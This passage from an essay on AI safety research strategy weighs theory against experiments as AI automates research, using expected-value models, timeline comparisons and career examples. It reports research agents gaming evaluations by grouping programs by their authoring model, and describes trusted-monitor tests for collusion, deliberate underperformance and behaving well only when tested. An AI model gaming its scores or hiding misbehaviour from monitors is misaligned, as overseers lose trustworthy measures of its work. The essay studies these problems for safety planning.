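Doubling any of the three doubles the result, but *c* matters most here because we know least about it, and so its range is much wider. In this model, the tenfold loss that Charbel-Raphaël expects would be, for example, a fall in *c* from 25% to 2.5%. A 0.4% chance could still justify someone's time if the agenda might prevent a catastrophe, but their other options might also prevent one.

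The evidence about *c* is mixed. Anthropic's agents benefited from vague human directions in one experiment but not from complete proposals in the other. They had scores to guide them both times, so a good start might matter more in conceptual work. The value of a human start also depends on the AI, which could be too weak to finish the theory or so strong that it may not need the help. One reader asked Nesov about ideas so difficult that an AI would have to do nearly all the work, which would make the human contribution negligible.

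Popularity can raise *u*, the chance that an agenda is taken up, while lowering *c*, the chance that the human start matters. If everyone already likes an agenda, AI will probably work on it whether or not another human contributes. With *s* at 20%, a popular agenda with *u* at 80% and *c* at 1% has a 0.16% chance of paying off, while an obscure one with *u* at 20% and *c* at 25% has a 1% chance. Theorists therefore shouldn't choose an agenda just because companies like it, but an agenda that nobody will take up can't pay off, however high *c* is.

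Charbel-Raphaël also worried that an unsound agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. Let *e* be the chance that an unsound start misleads the AI researchers who take it up, and suppose that this does as much harm as a successful start does good. The expected benefit becomes

*u* × [*s* × *c* − (1 − *s*) × *e*].

Both the benefit and the harm now scale with the chance that AI takes up the agenda, so persuading a company to run it amplifies the effect of the head start, whether good or bad. If *s* is 20%, the head start is worthwhile only if *c* is more than four times *e*. With *c* at 5%, a 1.25% chance of misleading the AI would cancel the benefit. The chance that the agenda is sound therefore determines whether the work helps, even though *c* has more influence on how much it helps.

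This worry has some basis. When Anthropic's agents worked on sycophancy, nearly all their methods built on one technique from human research. That technique was useful, and the agents' scores would have shown if it wasn't. Agents developing a theory of agency might build on a flawed definition just as readily, without any signal that it was flawed.

Charbel-Raphaël suggested leaving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or how to check results. A theorist could do this by recording the cases any definition has to handle and explaining why earlier attempts failed, instead of promoting a favorite definition. Those cases would still be useful if the theorist's own definition were wrong. They would also help people check the AI's output, and another reader thought preparing for such checks was one of the most valuable things to do before AI takes over the research.

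### Planning for longer timelines

David Manheim agreed with Nesov and thought people were treating their most likely timeline as if it were certain. Superintelligence might take a long time even if an early form of AGI arrives soon, and a longer wait would make slow theoretical work more valuable. But people sometimes argue that researchers should plan for short timelines even if long ones are just as likely, because short timelines carry a higher risk of AI takeover and fewer people are preparing for them.

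Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether short timelines offer more *leverage*, which they define as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. How much effort a timeline deserves then depends on both its probability and its leverage. They compare timelines in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

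Longer timelines give people more time to build up money, skills and understanding. The paper notes that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. The paper also expects AI to improve more gradually after automation on longer timelines, which would give people more time to use human-level AI researchers under their control, as Nesov's plan requires.

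They add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. To estimate how well it would go, they multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and having those people reflect and cooperate well. For 2027, Taylor's numbers give

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21,

and for 2035 they give 0.27, which is 29% more. MacAskill's numbers put 2035 54% ahead. Preparing for 2027 therefore has more leverage only if it can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29 to 54% more than preparing for 2035 can. Both authors rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

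Forethought stresses that these numbers are guesses and that it might have ranked the timelines differently on another day. It thinks that experienced researchers who can start useful work immediately probably meet the threshold for focusing on short timelines, while funders probably don't. But slow theory can do little to reduce risk by the end of 2027, even if the theorist is experienced. Forethought also points out that postponing work aimed at long timelines sometimes has a downside, especially when the work takes many years.

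Another invented example combines this with Charbel-Raphaël's estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks automation will come at the end of either 2027 or 2035. Empirical work would reduce the risk of takeover by 3 units in either case. Theory would reduce it by 6 units if automation comes in 2035, but by a tenth as much if it comes in 2027. The table shows how likely 2027 has to be before empirical work becomes the better choice.

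| Assumption | Empirical work is better if the chance of 2027 is above |
|---|---|
| Unfinished theory is worth nothing in 2027 | 50% |
| It is worth a tenth as much as in 2035 | 56% |
| Also, preventing takeover is worth 29 to 54% more in 2035 | 62 to 66% |
| Also, empirical work reduces risk by 4 units in 2027 instead of 3 | 53 to 58% |

If Nesov is right but the tenfold loss is real, his argument moves the threshold by only about six percentage points. Forethought's estimate of the value of the future adds another six to ten points. Those gains mostly disappear if empirical work is a third more effective on short timelines, which is plausible when few other people are ready to do it. The researcher's own forecast matters more than any of these adjustments, since someone 90% confident in the 2027 timeline should choose empirical work in every row of the table, while someone who gives it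 a 20% chance should choose theory.

The example generously assumes that theory would be twice as useful as empirical work by 2035. Nine years is only about a third of a 25-year chain. If alignment needs chains that long, theorists would need AI to finish their work on the 2035 timeline too, so they would have to leave it in a form that AI could use.

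## Other uses of human effort, and how to divide it

A researcher who doesn't want to spend years on work that AI will soon repeat has options besides starting a long theoretical project. Somebody has to decide what automated researchers will be scored on, build the systems they work in, and answer the questions that people will face before much AI help arrives. These jobs don't fit neatly into either parallel experiments or serial theory. For example, a hundred people could design a hundred tests at once, but it is hard to check whether any of the tests measures what matters.

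### Designing what AI will optimize

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues concluded from their experiment with automated researchers that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They hope agents will take over well-specified problems and leave people more time for vaguer, riskier ones. But agents can make progress on such a problem only when someone has found a measure that they can improve without merely learning to exploit it.

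Their weak-to-strong task shows some of the work involved. They needed a weak model that beat chance and a strong model that was much better, both small enough to train in under two hours. For the coding task, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, because otherwise a model could do well by guessing that answers to hard problems are wrong. They also took the programs from several language models so that one model's style wouldn't reveal the answers. The agents responded by grouping the programs by the model that wrote them and working out which groups were more often right.

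Researchers often test a method on data that differ from the training data, expecting tricks that depend on quirks of the training data to stop working. This safeguard also failed in mathematics and coding, where the agents' tricks still worked on the different data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents several kinds of data and then testing their methods on entirely new datasets. People would have to keep producing these, since a dataset is no longer new once agents have tuned their methods to it.

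AI may take over part of this work fairly soon. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, wrote in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that building evaluations seemed narrower and easier to formalize than AI research in general. He thought specialized AI systems might maintain millions of good evaluations at least one generation before AI could automate AI research as a whole.

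This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' conclusion if we distinguish building a test from deciding what to test for. In Hobbhahn's plan, AI agents first build complex test scenarios from people's specifications, and they start working out which threats the tests should cover only in the last step. Li and colleagues' benchmark experiments also support this distinction, because their agent made much more progress when people told it in detail what to build. A researcher who is mainly good at programming test environments may therefore have only a short time before AI catches up. Someone who can work out which observable behavior would give early warning of a catastrophe probably has longer, but much of that work is conceptual.

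People also have to protect a measure after designing it. A reader of Hobbhahn's proposal suggested treating measures like published software, with numbered versions, a public record of every correction, and rewards for anyone who can raise a score without improving safety. The reader also wanted several AI judges from different companies, with people checking 1 to 2% of their decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors, so using several judges might help less than the reader hoped, which makes the human checks more important.

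### Pipelines and research

Hobbhahn mainly argued that people should already be using AI for safety work in 2025, instead of waiting for better systems. In what he called *pipeline automation*, people design a procedure and AI carries it out, with some adaptation to each case. In *research automation*, AI takes over more and more of the research itself, including coming up with ideas. He thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more skeptical about its ability to automate research.

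One of his examples is a pipeline for a *trusted monitor*, a model that watches another model's actions and that developers have good reason to trust. Before a new model is ready, a team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches, deliberately does badly on tests, or is severely misaligned. The team runs these tests when the model arrives. If the results are good enough, the team uses the model in procedures it has already built, such as automated searches for weaknesses in other systems. Safety then improves soon after a new model appears, as programming tools do.

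The steps in such a pipeline often have to be done in a particular order. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, so people need ways to measure or reduce this ability before they rely on tests of its alignment. Hobbhahn thinks most arguments that a model is safe will depend on assumptions like this that build on one another, and that people should automate work on the earliest ones first. So building a pipeline can be quite serial even if each test could easily be split among a thousand agents.

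He described stages of research automation in which AI handles increasingly long and poorly defined projects. At one stage, it completes well-defined projects of about four hours and has some good ideas. At the next, it manages projects of eight hours or more, even poorly defined ones. Since then, AI has improved more at long projects than at poorly defined ones. Agents can now work productively for days on a problem with a score but still do badly on open questions.

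Hobbhahn expected researchers to spend more of their time steering automated researchers, so he wanted them to prepare, for example by developing measures that are hard to game and writing up well-defined projects for AI to carry out later. He thought people in some fields should already spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals instead of doing the projects. He noted that this suits highly parallelizable research better than very sequential research. A team can write proposals for independent projects in advance, but when projects build on each other, a later one may depend on what an earlier one finds.

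Anthropic's agents benefited from vague directions but not from complete human ideas, so a proposal that explains the problem and how to recognize a good solution may be more useful than one that specifies the method.

Interpretability needs both kinds of preparation. Once researchers have settled on a method for breaking a network's activations into meaningful pieces, AI can label the pieces, check the labels and try small variations on the method. Hobbhahn expected inventing an entirely new approach to be much harder for AI. He thought the best preparation was to become extremely clear about how to evaluate a new approach, which the field had struggled with for about five years. He also thought pipelines would make little difference for now in scalable oversight, where he saw a lack of conceptual progress as the main obstacle. So someone who wants to automate these fields still has conceptual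 work to do, although its purpose is to give AI a reliable test, as in Jenner's ideal.

Preparation also includes work other than experiments and theory, such as improving the physical security of a data center or changing how a company's staff think about risk. Such work can take months or years. Safety teams may also need their company's leaders to promise them computing power well before everyone wants it. AI can speed up the thinking in these projects, but it won't do much to speed up construction or make people less reluctant to change their habits.

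Hobbhahn also wanted safety methods that improve predictably as people spend more on computing power. He suggested that a funder give a new organization $2.5 million to automate one such method. The organization would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on experiments, and the remaining $400,000 on a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improved steadily over the series, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the organization would close or try again. This plan also depends on someone having designed a good measure of safety, because the result would mean little without one.

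He expected AI systems as good as the top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. But the preparation only has to give people a lead of a few months or years, so they can use each AI system to make the next one safer. One reader, who was raising money for an organization of this kind, thought building the necessary infrastructure could take more than two years. If so, people would have to start long before the models they want to use exist. Another reader thought individuals might do better to join a safety team at an AI company, because this work requires advanced models and a lot of computing power.

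Other readers worried that the plan would neglect theory. One argued that if people automate empirical alignment research without its theoretical foundations, they will probably have AI start improving itself without a framework that would still hold for a superintelligence. Carlsmith would answer that automated empirical work can help people learn to evaluate theory. That is a reason to automate experiments on evaluation early, but it doesn't help if a company automates whichever experiments are easiest and then builds a more capable system.

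### Questions that can't wait

Another approach is to start from the decisions people will have to make before AI can help them much. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob of the research organization Forethought argue for this in *Which questions can't we punt?* (published around the start of 2026), where "punt" means postpone. Their subject is AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI might go and what people should do about it, but their examples include aligning superintelligence.

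Researchers have more open questions than they can study. At some point, AI will greatly increase the amount of work that can go into those questions. A year of human work today could then matter very little, unless it helped before that point or made the AI help arrive sooner or work better. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob therefore want researchers to concentrate on the early period of the transition, which they say ends a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Their rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of one and a half to 15.

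They would assume that a question about a late stage should wait unless someone has a specific reason to work on it now. This rules out much of the work on how to align or govern a superintelligence. They are especially doubtful about research premised on a superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's, and about research on agents as their intelligence approaches some limit. They would continue work on the risks from early misaligned systems and on making AI safe enough to trust with later problems. Even for questions that should wait, they recommend a first attempt that takes little effort, in case they have misjudged what AI will do.

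This conflicts with an important part of the case for conceptual work. Someone who studies ideal agents hopes to find principles that will still hold for a superintelligence, and starts early because the work is slow. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob would often tell that person to wait, because later researchers will have better tools and a clearer view of the problem. Both sides expect AI to do a lot of research, but they disagree about whether that will include the theoretical work.

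The conflict is only partial, because the three authors also give high priority to some foundational questions, including developing better concepts for thinking about alignment. They think such concepts might help with early problems. They also think AI might learn to do research using existing concepts before it can invent new ones, in which case concepts that people develop now would help them use the AI labor. This second reason is close to Nesov's argument that human research gives people more directions to assign to AI.

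They would also start early on at least one question that may not matter until later: how beings of vastly different abilities can live together in healthy ways. They think the answer might need new theory and a lot of serial time. They accept that this can be a reason to start early, but they don't apply the same reasoning to theory in general. For agent foundations, their approach would favor asking in what sense today's AI systems are agents over proving what a perfect agent would do. They suspect that researchers neglect imperfect agents partly because idealized questions are easier to formalize.

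A commenter doubted that even the foundational questions were worth working on, because they seemed the slowest and the hardest to evaluate. The commenter saw no way to prioritize among slow, non-urgent questions that are hard for AI, except by trying to make AI better at answering them. Another reader replied that foundational work could help with early decisions, for example by showing which ways of building AI are safer. If researchers use a new concept in a decision within a year or two, they get some evidence about whether it is any good. The commenter's doubt is stronger for concepts that nobody will use until superintelligence arrives.

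Another reader pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, so it is unusually easy to postpone. Defenses against engineered diseases, by contrast, require people to build things, which takes time even with excellent advice. Experimental alignment work falls somewhere in between because its training runs take time.

### What a chance of AI help does to the value of work

In a comment on the essay, Ord agreed that researchers should consider whether AI will do the work later, but thought the essay gave this too much weight. He accepted that people should leave a topic alone if they knew that AI would do more than 100 times as much work on it before anyone needed the results. But they don't know this, because AI might advance quickly inside one company that ignores the topic, the work might need abilities that improve slowly, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected.

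Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does over 100 times as much work as people could, which leaves a year of human work worth at most 1% of its usual value. Otherwise, AI adds nothing noticeable and the year keeps its full value. The expected value is then at most

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505,

or about half. If the chance of AI help is 90%, the expected value falls to about 0.11, a roughly tenfold loss.

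A 50% chance that AI will make a project redundant halves its expected value, but that isn't always enough reason to work on something else. Ord thinks the value of one person's work can vary greatly by topic, and it isn't rare for the best project of one kind to be more than twice as good as the best of another. A researcher should therefore often prefer an excellent project with a 50% chance of becoming redundant to a mediocre one that is certain not to. If the chance were 90%, the project would have to be about ten times as good.

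Ord then applied this to a whole research community. He assumed *logarithmic returns*, meaning an extra year of work is worth half as much in a field that has already received twice as much work. Let *x* be the total work people do in a field, and *p* the chance that AI later makes it redundant. The value of an extra year is proportional to (1 − *p*)/*x*, ignoring the 1% or less that remains if AI does the work. People get the most from their time when this value is equal across equally important fields, because otherwise they could gain by moving someone to another field. Each of these fields should therefore receive work in proportion to 1 − *p*, the chance that AI doesn't do it.

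The table applies this to conceptual research and measurable experiments, treating them as equally important. The chances are invented.

| Chance that AI does the conceptual work in time | Chance that AI does the experiments in time | Split of human work, conceptual to experimental |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 89 to 11 |
| 60% | 90% | 80 to 20 |
| 90% | 90% | 50 to 50 |

In the middle row, conceptual work still gets 80% of the effort even when AI will probably do it too, because the 40% chance that AI won't do it is four times the 10% chance that AI won't do the experiments. The split is sensitive to how sure people are that AI will do the experiments. If that probability falls from 90% to 70%, the split becomes 57 to 43, and if it rises to 95%, the split becomes 89 to 11.

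"In time" also matters a lot, because some experiments, such as control evaluations, are urgent. Suppose we divide the experiments into urgent ones, which AI has a 20% chance of doing in time, and others, which it has a 90% chance of doing in time. If the chance for conceptual work is 60% and all three fields are equally important, the urgent experiments should get 62% of human effort, conceptual work 31%, and the other experiments 8%. Most of the effort then goes to experiments, although the same rule seemed to favor conceptual work before we divided them.

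Importance changes the shares too. If the experiments in the middle row of the table were four times as important as the conceptual work, the split would be even. The rule also applies to the total work in a field, including past work. If people have neglected a field, most new effort should go there until it catches up, even if its fair share of the total is small.

Ord wondered how much depended on his assumption that AI provides either overwhelming help or none. We can test this by supposing that the amount of AI help is certain. Say people have 100 units of work to divide, and AI will later add 50 units to conceptual research and 100 to experiments. If human and AI work are interchangeable, people should make the totals equal by doing 75 units of conceptual work and 25 of experiments. But if AI will add 200 units to experiments, people should do no experiments, because even 100 units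 of human conceptual work would bring the conceptual total to only 150. Ord concluded that a field should keep some human effort even when AI will very likely take it over, but this example shows that his conclusion depends on a real chance that AI help fails to arrive.

### Planning for help that may not arrive

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but not with treating the chance of AI help as a simple discount. Human work on a question that AI will probably answer is useful mainly if AI help doesn't arrive, so he thought researchers should ask how much they could achieve in that situation. He expected such futures to go significantly worse than ones with timely help, but he wasn't sure whether people would have more or less influence over them.

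A field with a 90% chance of redundancy deserves as much effort as one with an 80% chance if human work in the first field has twice its usual effect when AI help fails. Ord agreed that accounting for this difference was technically correct. He thought it was easy within a project, since a researcher can write for readers who have no advanced AI advice, but harder when choosing between projects.

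Cotton-Barratt also said that people may be able to make timely AI help more likely. Under Ord's assumptions, this could be very valuable. Suppose all the human work in a field is one unit, and there is a 50% chance that AI adds 100 more. With logarithmic returns, the AI work is worth ln 101, or about 4.6. Doubling the human work is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, if the AI help doesn't come and almost nothing if it does, so its expected value is about 0.35. Raising the chance of AI help from 50% to about 58% would be worth as much.

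This calculation favors building pipelines and better evaluations over doing the research by hand, but it relies on optimistic assumptions about automation. In a field where research consists of long chains of steps that must be done in order, 100 times as much labor may save very little time, and AI research that nobody can evaluate may be worthless. The calculation works best for measurable experiments, but AI companies already have good reasons to automate those. For conceptual research, it supports learning to judge AI's work more strongly than it supports producing more of it.

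The two also disagreed about how confident anyone can be. Cotton-Barratt didn't think 90% was a hard limit. If AI sets off an enormous burst of progress, he argued, some problems will come up only long after AI has made it very easy to think about them. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. He wanted to commit part of the overall effort, but not all of it, to the assumption that AI help will arrive in time.

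Ord still thought that few questions deserved more than 90%. Outside researchers might not have access to the best tools, and people might need an answer early enough to persuade others of it. AI might also become very good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual and philosophical work. So far, the evidence supports this last point better than Cotton-Barratt's comparison does, at least for conceptual alignment research. For experiments with a clear score, 90% seems reasonable unless people need the results soon.

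### Jenner's two reservations

Jenner suggested moving away from work that AI could soon do, but not too far, partly because it is hard to develop a research agenda or do conceptual work in a vacuum. Some experiments may therefore be worth doing now because the theory depends on them, even if AI could do them much faster later. But he expected researchers to choose different experiments, and probably a different number of them, if the only purpose was to support the theory.

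For example, a researcher trying to define a good explanation of a network's behavior might apply three possible definitions to one small model and see where the results differ. If all three lead to the same explanation, the researcher needs a harder case. If an obviously wrong explanation meets one of the definitions, the researcher has found a problem with that definition. The researcher wouldn't need to explain a hundred behaviors, as a team might if the explanations themselves were the goal.

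A reader added that doing a task by hand can help people automate it. A commenter on the Forethought essay made the same point by comparing automation to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the work well. Jenner agreed, but said that people with this goal, too, would choose different experiments than if they wanted the results. Someone who has explained ten behaviors by hand may have learned most of what they need to judge an AI's explanations, and may learn little from explaining ninety more.

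Jenner's other reservation was that he didn't trust his forecasts of which research AI would automate early. He therefore thought the field's mix of work perhaps shouldn't be extremely different from the one it would choose if it ignored automation. But he thought people could predict something about what AI would do first, so the mix should shift somewhat.

He was right to be cautious, because Africa's forecast for mathematics failed within months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also lists 14 mistakes that Ord often sees in forecasts of AI progress. The first is assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing, or steadily improving a score. Someone who makes that mistake about alignment research could easily think that AI will take over the whole field once it does well on benchmarks.

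We can include this doubt in Ord's rule. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of doing the conceptual work in time and a 90% chance of doing the experiments, but sees a one-in-three chance that these figures should be swapped. The average chances are then about 43% for conceptual work and 67% for experiments, and the split of people between the two is 63 to 37 instead of 89 to 11. A fairly large doubt about the forecast therefore moves many people back to experiments, but there is still a case for some shift toward theory.

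### One researcher's choice

Deciding how the whole field should divide its effort doesn't settle what any one person should do. A researcher who is very good at experiments might be studying something that AI will probably take over, such as small improvements to an interpretability method. That researcher could stay, retrain as a theorist, or move to experiments that people need before they can safely rely on automated research, which might include testing whether reviewers can find errors hidden in AI-written papers.

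Suppose the chance that AI does the work in time is 90% for the present experiments and 20% each for theory and the urgent experiments. A researcher who moves to theory produces nothing useful for a year, then has half the output of an experienced theorist for two years. One who moves to the urgent experiments loses three months, because most of their skills still apply. In each field, a fully productive year is worth one unit if AI doesn't make it redundant, and almost nothing if it does. All of these numbers are assumptions.

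If there are three years before AI can do most of the research, staying is worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units. Moving to theory is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and moving to the urgent experiments is worth 2.75 × 0.8 = 2.2. The table shows the same calculations for other lengths of time.

| Time before AI can do most of the research | Stay | Move to theory | Move to urgent experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
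| 3 years | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 years | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

In every row of the table, the researcher has good reason to leave the present work, but whether to become a theorist depends on how much time is left. With 18 months left, retraining is the better choice only if a year of theory is worth at least five times as much as a year of urgent experiments. The threshold falls to almost three times with three years left, and to about 1.3 times with eight. The table also favors theory, because it counts every productive year even if nobody finishes the work.

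If the chance that AI does the theory in time is 60% instead of 20%, the value of moving to theory halves. With 18 months left, the researcher would do better to stay than to retrain. With three years left, retraining would be worth 0.4 units and staying 0.3, but that difference is too small to justify a career change when the numbers are invented.

Two things could reduce or reverse the advantage of the urgent experiments. If everyone with experimental skills moved to them, an extra person would add less. With logarithmic returns and three years left, retraining in theory would be just as good once the experiments had received 2.75 times as much work as theory. The researcher might also be unusually good at theory. Someone who reached an experienced theorist's level in six months instead of three years would get 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 units from theory in three years, nearly as much as from the urgent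 experiments.

The researcher could also help with theory without retraining. Jenner's first reservation suggests that theorists need people who can quickly check whether a definition works on a real model. An experimenter could join a theory project for a few months and keep most of the value of their existing skills. To find out whether a full move makes sense, the researcher could spend a month trying to turn one vague worry into a precise test, then ask an experienced theorist to look for cases that break it. This would take less than 3% of the three years and let the researcher improve some of the guesses in the table.
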